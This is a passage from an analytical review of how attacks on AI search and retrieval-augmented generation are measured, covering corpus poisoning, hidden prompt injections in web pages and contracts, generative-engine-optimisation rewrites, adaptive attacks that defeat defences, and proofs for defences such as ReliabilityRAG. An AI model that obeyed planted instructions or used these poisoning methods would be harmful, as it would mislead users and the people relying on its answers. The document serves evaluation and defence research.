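The interval for TrustRAG's contrast on HotpotQA lies entirely above zero, so the contrast is probably not due to chance, but this doesn't show that TrustRAG protects the system. The interval for N is wide enough that TrustRAG might have reduced target-positive answers by up to 13 points or increased them by up to 12.

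The contrast can also mislead in the other direction. On HotpotQA, KeywordAgg cut the clean total from 17 to 7 and left the poisoned total at 60. This is an improvement, but its contrast is negative. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG has a higher contrast than KeywordAgg, but it left 46 target-positive answers under attack, compared with 42 for KeywordAgg. Dahal and Xiong therefore report N, H and the totals alongside the contrast.

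With five planted passages per question, TrustRAG did much better on HotpotQA. It prevented 65 target-positive answers and introduced one, so the total fell from 96 to 32. Some simpler defences did worse with more planted passages. Two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the passages' retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 target-positive answers when there was one planted passage, but none of 96 when there were five, because all five passages the model read were then planted and none stood out.

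Dahal and Xiong also removed the planted passages and had the model answer again. Of the 60 HotpotQA answers that contained the target when no defense was used, 14 had also contained it in the clean run. In 45 of the other 46, the target disappeared when the planted passages were removed. The raw ASR was 60%, but the attack seems to have caused the target to appear in only about 45% of answers.

### The same answers, scored again

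All of these totals come from text matching, which counts an answer as target-positive even if it says that the attacker's claim is wrong. Dahal and Xiong therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each saved answer endorsed the claim. For HotpotQA with one planted passage, the results changed completely:

| Poisoned results | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing the attacker's text | 60 | 60 |
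| Answers judged to endorse it | 35 | 11 |
| Answers the judge was uncertain about | 9 | 10 |

TrustRAG had no net effect on successful attacks when they were counted by text matching, but it cut them by about two-thirds when they were counted by judged endorsement. The uncertain answers can't explain the drop. Even if all 10 uncertain answers with TrustRAG were endorsements and none of the 9 without it were, the total would still fall from 35 to 21.

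Dahal and Xiong don't give a confidence interval for the fall from 35 to 11. Treating the 100 questions as independent gives intervals of roughly 26–45% and 6–19%, but the true intervals are probably wider because each group of ten questions shares planted passages. Dahal and Xiong do give intervals for comparisons between defences. Among the 79 HotpotQA questions with a clear verdict for both defences, TrustRAG's endorsement rate was 26.6 points lower than KeywordAgg's (interval 15.4 to 37.5 points).

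The new scoring also reversed the ranking on Natural Questions. KeywordAgg left fewer successful attacks than TrustRAG when measured by text matching (42 against 46), but more when measured by judged endorsement (20 against 7).

The researchers then read the 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers in which TrustRAG appeared to have added or removed the attacker's text. They confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only 6 of the 20 additions. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the attacker's claim while questioning or rejecting it, so much of the apparent harm came from answers that warned the user.

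These 40 pairs account for a net fall of only 10 endorsements, while the judge found a fall of 24. Most of the remaining 14 probably come from the 40 questions where both answers contained the attacker's text, but the undefended answer endorsed it and the defended one did not. Text matching can't detect that kind of improvement. Some of the gap may also come from the judge's mistakes.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled another sample of 100 answers without knowing which model or defence had produced them. Five had no attacker's target. On the other 95, the judge agreed with their labels 64 times, was uncertain 26 times and disagreed 5 times. Agreement was 93% when the judge gave a clear verdict, but 67% if uncertainty counts as disagreement. The sample deliberately included many difficult answers, so agreement on typical ones may be higher. Labels from an outside team would have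 been a stronger check than the researchers' own.

A system that refuses every question endorses no planted claims, so a fall in endorsements doesn't show that its answers are still useful. Dahal and Xiong tried to measure how often TrustRAG correctly answered 200 clean HotpotQA questions, but the judge was uncertain about 147 of them. TrustRAG probably reduces endorsement of planted claims in this test, but it's unknown how much, if at all, it worsens answers for ordinary users.

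### Placebo documents

Tests of AI search can include a placebo document, much as drug trials include a pill with no active ingredient to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of taking any pill. The placebo document enters the system the same way the attack does but leaves out the part meant to cause harm.

Suppose the air purifier appears in 5% of clean answers, in 9% when the researchers add an ordinary page about it, and in 12% when that page also contains hidden instructions. The attack page adds 7 percentage points in total, of which 4 come from adding a relevant page and 3 from the instructions.

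*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) uses two placebos to test detectors of prompt injections in contracts. One is an ordinary clause about how to send notices, inserted where an attack would go. A detector that flags it is reacting to the edit, not to an attack. The other is a harmless instruction for any AI system reading the contract to mention the effective date. A detector that flags only this one is reacting to instructions to AI systems in general.

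Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, apply the idea to search. They used 623 queries from two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (health and nutrition). For each query, they added five documents to the collection, in one of three main versions:

- the text of the query and nothing else
- the query followed by neutral text, taken from unrelated documents in the same collection and about as long as the hostile text
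- the query followed by hostile text, in the form of prompt injections from an existing test set.

Comparing the three separates the effects of repeating the query, adding text of any kind, and adding hostile text in particular.

The researchers measured how much the added documents pushed down the legitimate ones. Their measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results, so a lower score means more damage. They tested BM25, which matches keywords, latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older way of matching by meaning, and a hybrid of the two. The study gives the clean and hostile scores directly, and the other two columns follow from the differences it reports:

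| Collection and retriever | Clean | Query + neutral text | Query + hostile text | Query only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| SciFact, LSA | 0.295 | 0.131 | 0.119 | 0.118 |
| SciFact, hybrid | 0.465 | 0.194 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.177 |
| NFCorpus, LSA | 0.221 | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| NFCorpus, hybrid | 0.267 | 0.197 | 0.160 | 0.122 |

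With BM25, repeating the query caused almost all of the damage, and the text that followed made little or no difference. A researcher who had tested only the hostile version might have attributed the drop from 0.662 to 0.255 to the prompt injection, when the query text caused it on its own.

For LSA on NFCorpus, whether hostile text appears to weaken or strengthen the attack depends on the comparison. Adding hostile text made the documents less damaging than the query alone, by 0.045 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.059), but more damaging than adding neutral text, by 0.037 (0.029 to 0.046). This is because any extra text dilutes the match with the query, and the neutral text diluted it more.

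Sung and colleagues don't conclude that this retriever responds to malicious meaning. The neutral text may differ from the hostile text in topic and vocabulary as well as in intent. Similarly, *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) found that, in work on defences against poisoning, any one control understated the problem on some collections and overstated it on others. It also found that two earlier studies, each using a single control, had reached opposite conclusions.

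A smaller check used BGE-small, a more modern retriever that matches by meaning. With the query alone, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every query in both collections. Adding hostile text left the share of such queries at 100% on SciFact and lowered it to 98.8% on NFCorpus. This check didn't test neutral text, so it can't separate the effect of hostile text from the effect of adding any text.

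Real attackers rarely know the exact query, but knowing a few of its words may be enough. For 162 longer SciFact queries, documents with two randomly chosen query words, followed by hostile text, reached the hybrid retriever's top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, the figure was 89.5%.

The study also shows that planting many attacks in one collection can spoil a test's controls. When the researchers added the documents for all the queries at once, planted documents made up 22–31% of the collection, and some appeared in the results for the wrong queries. With LSA on NFCorpus, 80.5% of queries returned a document planted for that query, but 96.6% returned at least one planted document. Researchers who use this setup therefore need to check that the attacks don't interfere with each other, and to keep a separate clean copy of the collection for the baseline.

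As with TrustRAG, a clean run was useful here for testing a defence, in this case a filter that rejected documents repeating nearly all of the query's words. With the hybrid retriever, the filter kept every full-query attack out of the top ten in both SciFact and NFCorpus. On clean searches, it lowered the SciFact score only from 0.465 to 0.440 but halved the NFCorpus score, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus queries are short, so a legitimate document can easily contain every word.

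Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, without having a language model write answers. The hostile text consists of instructions to a language model, so it should have most of its effect after retrieval. Measuring that effect would require testing the same three versions of each document and counting how often the final answer follows the instructions.

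## Does doubling the baseline mean that an attack works?

Chen, Hong and colleagues report that two of their new page designs double the baseline manipulation rate, but their published figures don't show what that rate was. The figures are shares of the attackers' combined successes, so readers can compare the designs but can't tell how often any of them succeeded.

### 450 websites, one domain

The researchers set up 450 small websites under a domain they controlled, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product. GPT-4o mini wrote the basic text. The sites were split evenly among nine page types. Seven types were attacks, including the two in the headline claim: *rewritten-query stuffing*, which adds guesses at the system's rewritten queries, and *segmented text*, which halves the average paragraph length. The other two types were baselines. One was a plain page with the basic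 text, and the other was a traditional spam page, with a promotional passage inserted into an unrelated news article.

The researchers then asked each AI search system to recommend a product, repeated the question ten times, and counted how often each site appeared. In the prompt, they told each system to search only their domain and recommend only results from it. This kept the test pages away from real shoppers, but it also removed outside competition, since any recommendation that followed the instructions had to go to one of the 450 sites. The experiment can therefore show which designs a system recommends most often, but not whether it would choose any of them over a real manufacturer's page.

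ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open any of the test pages. The results cover the other seven systems.

### Shares of a fixed total

The study's results table has two rows for each system, one for the pages it retrieved and one for the pages in its final answers. Each percentage is one page type's share of all the appearances by test pages, although the percentages are labelled success rates in the heading. In Perplexity's retrieval row, plain pages account for 7.29%, spam pages 0%, stuffed pages 19.79%, segmented pages 28.12% and the other five types together 44.79%. These add up to 100% apart from rounding, as does every other row except Open WebUI's final-answer row, which is all zeros because the system retrieved test pages but recommended none of them.

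If all nine designs worked equally well, each would have a share of 11.1%. A design with an 11% share does no better than the average test page, even though "an 11% success rate" sounds like a modest threat.

The shares don't show how many appearances there were. Every figure in Perplexity's final row is a multiple of 12.5%, so the row could come from as few as eight appearances in ten answers. Segmented pages have a 37.5% share, which would be three of those eight. The 50 segmented sites had 50 × 10 = 500 chances to appear, so three appearances would be a rate of 0.6%. If every count were 166 times higher, the shares would be the same, but segmented pages would have appeared 498 times, a rate of 99.6%. Komo's final row could come from 41 appearances or any multiple of 41.

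The small totals are much more plausible, since an AI answer usually recommends only a few products. If they are right, some of the results depend on very few websites. On GPT Researcher, stuffed pages make up 21.74% of the retrieved appearances, which fits 10 out of 46. Those ten appearances could come from ten different sites that appeared once each, or from a single site that appeared in all ten runs, in which case the result would be evidence about one website rather than about a design.

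A share can also rise while an attack is failing. On Perplexity, segmented text rose from 28.12% of retrieved pages to 37.5% of recommended ones, and Chen, Hong and colleagues take rises like this as a sign that content matters more in the final stage. But with the smallest totals that fit the reported percentages, appearances of segmented pages fell from 27 to 3. Their share rose because appearances of the other types fell by a larger proportion.

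For the same reason, one design's share depends on which other designs are in the test. Segmented pages made up 65.22% of the retrieved appearances on GPT Researcher. If the researchers had left them out and the other designs had appeared just as often, the share for stuffed pages would have been 62.5% instead of 21.74%.

### Which baseline doubled?

Dividing one share by another in the same row cancels out the unknown total. Since every page type had 50 sites and the same ten runs, the result is also the ratio of the two types' appearance rates. This makes it possible to check the claim about doubling. The study says that rewritten-query stuffing doubled the exposure rate in five systems, without saying which of the two baselines it means. Dividing the published shares gives these ratios:

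| System | Retrieved: stuffed ÷ plain | Retrieved: stuffed ÷ spam | Final: stuffed ÷ plain | Final: stuffed ÷ spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.7 | baseline 0 | baseline 0 | baseline 0 |
| Komo | 2.9 | baseline 0 | 11 | baseline 0 |
| Open WebUI | 3.0 | 10.5 | no appearances | no appearances |
| Khoj | 1.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 14 |
| Storm | 1.7 | 17 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Perplexica | 0.4 | baseline 0 | 0 | both 0 |
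| GPT Researcher | baseline 0 | baseline 0 | baseline 0 | baseline 0 |

"Baseline 0" means that stuffed pages appeared but the baseline pages never did, so there is no ratio to calculate. Counting those cases as doublings gives the following totals:

- Against the plain page, stuffing at least doubled the appearances in four systems at retrieval and three in the final answers.
- Against the spam page, it did so in all seven systems at retrieval and five in the final answers.

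Only the last of these matches the study's figure of five, and the baseline was zero in three of those five systems. The spam page is also very easy to outperform, because a news article with an advertisement in the middle is a poor answer to a request for a product recommendation, whether or not the system recognises it as spam.

On Perplexica, the plain page did better than the attack. It accounted for 20.25% of retrieved appearances, against 7.59% for stuffed pages, and 19.35% of final appearances, against none for stuffed pages.

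The figure of five systems fits the other design, segmented text. At retrieval, segmented text at least doubled the plain page's share in four systems and appeared in a fifth system where the plain page did not, so the study may have attached the figure to the wrong design. But even segmented text did worse than the plain page on Storm, with 9.54% of the retrieved appearances against 13.90%.

The claim in the abstract is easier to reproduce as an average. Across the seven systems, the average retrieval share was 20.1% for stuffed pages and 10.2% for plain ones, a ratio of 1.97. This average gives every system equal weight, however many test pages it returned. Using the smallest totals that fit each row, stuffed pages were retrieved 199 times and plain pages 114 times, a ratio of about 1.7. In the final answers, the totals were 72 and 51, a ratio of 1.4. So stuffing probably did help on average,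 but its advantage in the final recommendations may have been well short of double.

### Attacks can lower the baseline

The plain pages had to compete with seven kinds of attack page for a limited number of places, which probably made them appear less often than they would have without any attacks. Suppose that a system recommends nine of the 450 sites in each answer. If all the sites were plain, each group of 50 would get one place on average. If two of the groups adopt attacks that win them 2.5 places each, the other seven groups share the remaining four places, or 0.57 each. An attack page then appears 4.4 times as often as a plain one, but only 2.5 times as often as it would have if nobody had attacked. The researchers would have needed a run in which all 450 sites were plain to measure that second ratio.

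When one publisher changes a page, the results for other publishers change too. Martinez calls this problem interference and recommends repeating a test with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pages altered.

Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, ran a test of this kind on 1,000 questions, each with five sources. They rewrote between none and all four of a target page's rivals and measured the target's share of the answer text, giving more weight to text near the beginning. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b writing the answers, the target's share was:

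| What the target page did | No rivals rewritten | Average over five levels of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.03% | 17.99% |
| Added quotations | 21.96% | 19.60% |
| Added statistics | 23.08% | 21.65% |

Adding statistics to a page raised its share by 15% over leaving it unchanged when no rivals had rewritten their pages, and by 20% on average across the levels of competition. The relative gain was larger under competition only because the baseline fell. The share of the page with added statistics also fell, from 23.08% to 21.65%.

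When rivals also rewrote their pages, adding quotations was still 9% better than doing nothing, so the publisher had good reason to do it. But the page ended up with 19.60% of the answer, less than the 20.03% it had before anyone rewrote anything. When all four rivals had rewritten their pages, every method that used a single type of rewrite left the page with less than its starting share.

The original GEO experiment has the same constraint. Aggarwal and colleagues scaled visibility so that the five sources in an answer always total 100%. The 7.9 percentage points a page gained from added quotations therefore came from the other four sources.

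Aggarwal and colleagues also tried optimising all five pages at once. When every page added references, the page that Google had ranked first lost 30.3% of its visibility on average, while the page ranked fifth gained 115.1%. The changes for all five positions average about +25%, even though total visibility can't grow, because averaging relative changes gives a page with little visibility as much weight as one with a lot. If one page falls from 40% to 30% and another rises from 10% to 20%, the average relative change is +37.5%, but their combined visibility is still 50%. The paper reasonably presents the result as good news for small publishers, but a top-ranked publisher that follows the same advice can lose almost a third of its visibility.

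### Do the rewrites work at all?

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) are much more sceptical about GEO in *C-SEO Bench*. They tested rewriting methods, most of them from Aggarwal and colleagues, on about 1,900 queries in six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. For each query, a language model received up to about ten pages and cited them in its answer. The researchers measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite.

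With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a statistically significant improvement. (The paper counts nine methods, but its results table lists ten, which would make 60 combinations.) Putting a summary for language models at the top of the page moved retail products up by 0.36 places and video games by 0.24. A rewrite that combined several methods moved retail products up by 0.18 places. No method significantly improved rankings for web questions, news or debates. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method worked in any domain, and the summary moved retail products down by 0.32 places.

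Even the best result was unreliable. With GPT-4o mini, the summary left 61.0% of retail products where they were, raised 26.2% and lowered 12.8%.

Puerto and colleagues also measured the effect of moving a page to the top of the model's input without changing its text. This raised retail products by 2.77 places, nearly eight times the gain from the best rewrite. A page's position in the input depends on its retrieval rank, so ordinary SEO may help a seller more than any of the rewrites.

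The gains from rewriting also shrank as more pages used the same method, and approached zero when all of them did. That end point is guaranteed by the measure, because the average position in a complete ranking of ten pages is always 5.5, so they can't all move up. The measure doesn't determine how quickly the gains shrink before then, so the steady decline for the two best methods is an empirical finding.

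Puerto and colleagues say that the two papers differ because they measure different things. Aggarwal and colleagues counted the words an answer devotes to a page, and an answer can go from giving a page one sentence to giving it three while still citing it second. This is a good point, but the published figures give little support for Puerto and colleagues' further claim that the original results generally get worse once position is taken into account. For quotations, the share is 27.8% without the adjustment for position and 27.2% with it, a drop much smaller than the rise from the 19.3% baseline. Eight of the nine methods still beat the baseline after the adjustment.

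The choice of language model may explain more of the disagreement. Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that adding quotations raised a page's share by 41%. Sourirajan and colleagues used the same test questions and a very similar measure with newer models, and the increase was only about 10% with gpt-oss-120b and 12% with Llama 3.3 70B. They also used a different model to rewrite the pages, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the "up to 40%" figure is probably out of date, even for the kind of test that produced it.

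### Improvement over a bad start

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) collected 13,746 shopping requests based on Reddit posts and paired each with ten Amazon listings. In each of 2,000 tests, a language model rewrote one listing without seeing the shopper's request, and the researchers compared its rank before and after. They used five models to rank the products.

They first had GPT-4.1 rewrite the listings using fifteen prompts based on common ideas about what makes a good product description. Only four prompts raised the listings on average across the five models, by 0.02 to 0.14 places. One of the fifteen asked for a short story instead of a product description. The researchers included it as a negative control, expecting it to fail, and it lowered listings by more than four places.

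They then had a language model improve each prompt over many rounds, using the ranking results as feedback. This raised the scores in 63 of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranking model, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. The prompt that asked for an advertising style originally lowered listings by 1.82 places on average. After optimisation it raised them by 0.20, which is about two places better than the original prompt but only a fifth of a place better than leaving the listing alone. The best optimised prompt raised listings by 0.29 places.

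Switching to a different rewriting model made more difference. With a single sentence of instructions, GPT-5's rewrites raised products by an average of 0.56 places and Claude Sonnet 4.5's raised them by 0.57. GPT-4o mini's rewrites lowered them by 0.36 with the same sentence. Someone who tested only a weak rewriting model could therefore conclude that GEO doesn't work, when a seller with a better model would see a modest gain. Bagga and colleagues had only one seller rewrite at a time, so these gains might shrink if rivals rewrote too.

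### What a fixed ranker makes comparable

The studies above are hard to compare because they use different pages, prompts and measures. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by testing 15 methods in the same way. Their benchmark is unrelated to the question set of the same name from Aggarwal and colleagues. They used 729 items, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten, with each item in turn as the target. A language model ranked each list before and after the attack, with the items presented in ten random orders, and the researchers took the target's median rank.

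Their main measure is the *normalised rank gain*:

gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (items in the list − 1).

An item that rises from eighth to fifth in a list of ten has a gain of 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33. Moving from last to first gives 1, and keeping the same position gives 0.

They also report how often the target finishes first, and how often the attack moves it there from a lower place. The second figure is needed because 9% of the items were already first. One attack, called STS, adds an optimised string of text to a product description. After this attack, 10% of the targets ranked first, but the attack hadn't moved any of them there. One item in a list of ten must come first, so if every item takes a turn as the target, about 10% will rank first without any attack. The researchers could test STS on only 30 items, so this result is weak evidence about the method, but it shows clearly why the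 baseline matters.

The benchmark also measures *stealth*, or how hard an attack is to detect. One test is a keyword filter for promotional language, and another checks whether the altered text is unusually hard for a language model to predict, as garbled text would be. The third uses a language model to judge whether the description is meant to influence a ranking system. The researchers set this judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of unaltered descriptions, the same proportion as the keyword filter. They then replaced every flagged description with the original and calculated how much of the rank gain remained.

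| Method | Rank gain | Moved to first place | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after the keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank (adds optimised text) | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Combined rewrite | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| TAP (tries many additions and keeps the best) | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 |

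The TAP figures are for the version that used Qwen2.5 14B to write the additions. The proportion of attacks a filter flags isn't a reliable guide to how well it protects. The judge flagged 31% of the combined rewrites but removed only about 14% of their rank gain, because most of the rewrites it caught hadn't raised the product's rank. The keyword filter removed 88% of the gain from the same method.

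Nimase and colleagues also showed how much the results depend on the test procedure. They took product descriptions that StealthRank had already altered and scored them with both StealthRank's own evaluation script and the shared procedure. The average rank gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's script and 0.05 with the shared procedure. On one of the five datasets, it fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The attack text was identical, but the two procedures formatted the model's input and worded the query differently, and only the shared procedure took the median over ten orders. The researchers didn't test these differences separately, so it's unclear which mattered most.

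The same problem arises when comparing results for the combined rewrite across papers. With GPT-4o mini both rewriting and ranking, Nimase and colleagues found a gain of 0.082, or about 0.7 places in a list of ten. Puerto and colleagues used the same method and model, but their largest gain in any domain was 0.18 places. The two studies used different items, prompts and scoring rules. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader unaware of these differences might think that one team had found a rewrite about four times as powerful.

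With a fixed procedure, it makes sense to call one method stronger than another. The methods also ranked similarly across four language models, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but the size of the gains varied. The combined rewrite gained 0.082 with GPT-4o mini and 0.279 with Mistral 7B, so a result from one model is a poor estimate of how far the same attack would move a product on another.

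Even with a fixed ranker, a comparison can be unfair if some methods are allowed to change more of the page than others. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that a method allowed to rewrite a whole page may beat one that can only add a short string, even if it is no better at finding effective changes. Likewise, one AI search system may look more resistant than another just because it faced weaker edits. *Humanity's Last Choice* proposes that every test specify which parts of the page a method may change, what kinds of change it may make, and what it must leave intact.

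The page designs that Chen, Hong and colleagues tested would need this kind of specification too. One design, segmented text, split up the existing paragraphs. Another, relevance enhancement, removed irrelevant passages and added more product description, so any advantage could come from the extra information. The spam baseline was a news article on a different subject, so an attack page may beat it only because the page is about the product.

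## How much does the result depend on the attacker who was tested?

Suppose a researcher tests an attack page for the Quill 3, and the AI search system recommends the purifier in 1 of 100 answers. This 1% ASR could mean that the system is hard to manipulate, or that the page is a poor attack that would fail against any system.

One way to tell a resistant system from a weak attack is to use a *positive control*, which means running the same attack on a system that researchers already know is easy to manipulate. A 1% success rate on the tested system is some evidence of resistance if the attack works 70 times out of 100 on the control, but almost none if it works only twice. Chen, Ren and colleagues' results include such a control, because the attacks that never succeeded against one model succeeded 31.4% of the time against another.

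But a positive control only shows that an attack can beat a weak system. An attacker with more time, or one who has studied the stronger system, might still beat it. An ASR therefore needs a *threat model*, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have.

### A bigger budget

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin show how much the limit on the attacker's effort can matter. They made small random changes to irrelevant passages, such as swapping letters or repeating words, and after each round kept the versions that the retriever scored highest. An attack succeeded if the retriever ranked the passage first for the query among 8.8 million passages.

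The researchers attacked an ordinary retriever and one they had trained to resist this kind of edit. With the small budget, the attack kept 8 versions of a passage and tried 8 changes to each, for up to 128 rounds. With the large budget, it kept 16 versions and tried 16 changes to each, for up to 512 rounds. That raises the maximum number of candidates from 8,192 to 131,072.

| | ASR, small budget | ASR, large budget |
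|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retriever | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained retriever | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Training seems to prevent 87% of the successful attacks with the small budget but prevents 22% with the large one. A positive control would not have exposed the problem, because the small-budget attack worked well on the ordinary retriever.

The training did help, though. With the large budget, the attack needed an average of 63 rounds against the ordinary retriever and 263 against the trained one, counting each failure as 512 rounds. This roughly fourfold increase in work describes the defence better than either ASR does. Evaluators can show this kind of effect by reporting the ASR at several budgets. If the ASR is still rising at the largest budget, its limit is still unknown.

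A web publisher couldn't easily run this attack, because it requires the retriever's score for every version of the passage. The 78% is therefore a poor forecast for live AI search, but the 9% is also a poor forecast.

The type of attack matters as well as the budget. Tamber and colleagues also trained re-rankers against different attacks and tested each one against all of them. These are the ASRs at the strongest training setting:

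| Re-ranker | Random edits | Edits guided by the re-ranker's internals | Edits guided by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Trained against random edits | 30.2% | 92.1% | 88.7% | 23.4% |
| Trained against inserted text | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 0.39% |

In the last column, an attack succeeds if an unrelated sentence raises the score of a relevant passage. A developer who tested the third re-ranker only with inserted sentences would report an ASR of 0.39%, but edits succeeded against it slightly more often than against the re-ranker with no special training.

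### Attacks built for a simpler pipeline

Yin and colleagues found that some attacks lose most of their effect when they have to pass through a whole search system. The extra stages may offer less protection against an attacker who knows about them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*.

They planted documents meant to make a system give a false answer of the attacker's choice. The simple pipeline had only a retriever and a language model. The fuller one also split documents into short chunks before retrieval and re-ranked the results. With GPT-4o answering questions from Natural Questions, the ASRs were:

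| Attack | Simple pipeline | With chunking and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| New attack, designed for the fuller pipeline | 92.81% | 92.19% |

The pattern was the same across three question sets and six language models. In the fuller pipeline, the success rates of the earlier attacks fell from 84–96% to 12–37%, while the new attack's rate stayed at about 89–96%.

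The earlier attacks were not designed for this pipeline and treat a document as a single unit. After chunking, no single chunk matches the query as well as the whole document did. Re-rankers also rank passages higher when they answer the question on their own, which the chunks often don't. When Nie and colleagues removed the parts of their own attack that dealt with these problems, its ASR dropped to 14.2%, about the same as the older attacks.

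Without the last row of the table, the same experiment would have looked like good evidence that chunking and re-ranking block most poisoning. The 99.78% from Chen, Hong and colleagues has the same limitation, because spammers had made those pages to rank in Google. To support a claim that AI search is inherently resistant, a study would need to show that attackers who specifically tried to beat AI search had failed.

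Evaluators can get an early warning that an attack's success rate could rise by checking which stage stopped it. One of Yin and colleagues' prompt injections worked far more often when the model always received the page containing it than when the system had to find that page first. Its low success rate in the full system could rise if someone wrote a version that was easier to retrieve.

The test conditions favored the new attack. The researchers put its documents straight into the collection, and in the main version they refined the text using open models of the same general type as the target's. The attack's success also depended on the pipeline. Its ASR was roughly 70–77% with chunks of only 128 characters and a method that takes the whole document into account when representing each chunk. TrustRAG lowered its ASR with GPT-4o on Natural Questions from 92% to 69%.

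The study's text says that removing the re-ranking component hurts the attack most, but its results show a larger drop for another component. The study also doesn't report an ASR for the clean run, in which there was no attack. With Qwen2.5 7B, PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 14.81% in the fuller pipeline, even though accuracy was slightly higher than in the clean run (41.10% against 40.89%). Some of those answers may have matched the attacker's target without any attack, in which case the older attacks did even worse than the table suggests.

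### The document collection matters too

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran the same kind of attack on two collections, one from a question-and-answer site about computer security and one from Wikipedia. Each attack planted a pair of documents that work together. An attack fully succeeded only if the system retrieved both documents for the target question but retrieved them in fewer than 30% of harmless searches, so that they would be hard to notice.

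The samples are small. A pilot with nine attacks per collection had one full success on the security site and none on Wikipedia. The larger tests used 50 and 25 attacks:

| Collection and retriever | Attack | Both documents retrieved | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security site, matching by meaning | Original | 19 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Security site, meaning plus keywords | Original | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
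| Security site, meaning plus keywords | Designed for both | 25 of 25 | 5 to 11 of 25 |
| Wikipedia, either retriever | Original | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

On Wikipedia, the attacks did not meet the rule for full success because the planted documents came up too often, in at least 92% of harmless searches on average. This would make the attack easier for an operator to spot, but anyone who asked the target question would still have received both documents every time. Wikipedia therefore looks like the safer collection by this rule, even though its users would be more exposed to the attack.

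Adding keyword matching seemed to solve the problem on the security site, where retrieval of both documents fell from 19 of 50 to none, although zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Thornton then tried an *adaptive attack*, one revised in response to the system or defence being tested. He added keywords to the documents in 25 configurations, all of which failed. If he had stopped there, he could have reported that the defence had survived adaptive testing. But a more thorough adaptive attack, which optimised for meaning and keywords together, got both documents retrieved every time.

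Thornton argues that the combined retriever still makes attacks harder, citing success rates of 38% before and 20–44% afterwards. But the 38% counts retrieval of both documents, while the 20–44% counts full success. Measured consistently, retrieval of both documents rose from 38% to 100%, and full success rose from 6% to 20–44%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the later attack ran on a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full 67,941, and planted documents have less competition in a smaller collection.

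He also tested a network security company's product documentation in three scenarios. Documents optimised for other collections were never retrieved, while those optimised for this one ranked first or second all three times. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why a failed attack on a collection is weak evidence of how well an attacker who knows that collection would do.

### Testing that adapts and repeats

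The same has happened with defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. In 2025, researchers showed that some defences with an ASR of about 1% against fixed attacks had an ASR above 95% against attacks adapted to them.

Official guidance on this problem comes mainly from work on AI agents, which use tools and read outside material such as websites and emails. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers testing these agents. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection, so the guidance is relevant to AI search.

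Part of the advice is to repeat attacks. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. (US AISI, the US AI Safety Institute, is CAISI's former name.) The summary recommends continuing to test new attack strategies.

Running one weak attack 50 times gives a better estimate of how well that attack works, but it doesn't show what a better attack could do. An evaluator who wants to claim that a system resists manipulation needs to repeat attacks and also adapt them, and to report how many attempts the attackers had, what they knew about the system and what feedback they received.

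### What a proof can guarantee

Testing can show that an attack works, but it can't show that no attack will. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of attack, provided that its assumptions hold. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, offer such a proof for a defence designed for AI search. The defence has four steps:

1. The language model answers the question separately from each retrieved page.
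2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If there is a tie, it prefers the group with higher-ranked pages.
4. The language model writes the final answer from that group alone.

The simplest guarantee assumes a perfect contradiction checker. If fewer than half the pages are corrupted, the system selects all the honest pages and none of the corrupted ones. Suppose six of ten pages are honest and name the Alder 2 as the quietest purifier, while four corrupted pages name the Quill 3. The six honest pages form a group with no contradictions. Any such group that includes a corrupted page must leave out all six honest ones, so it can have at most four pages.

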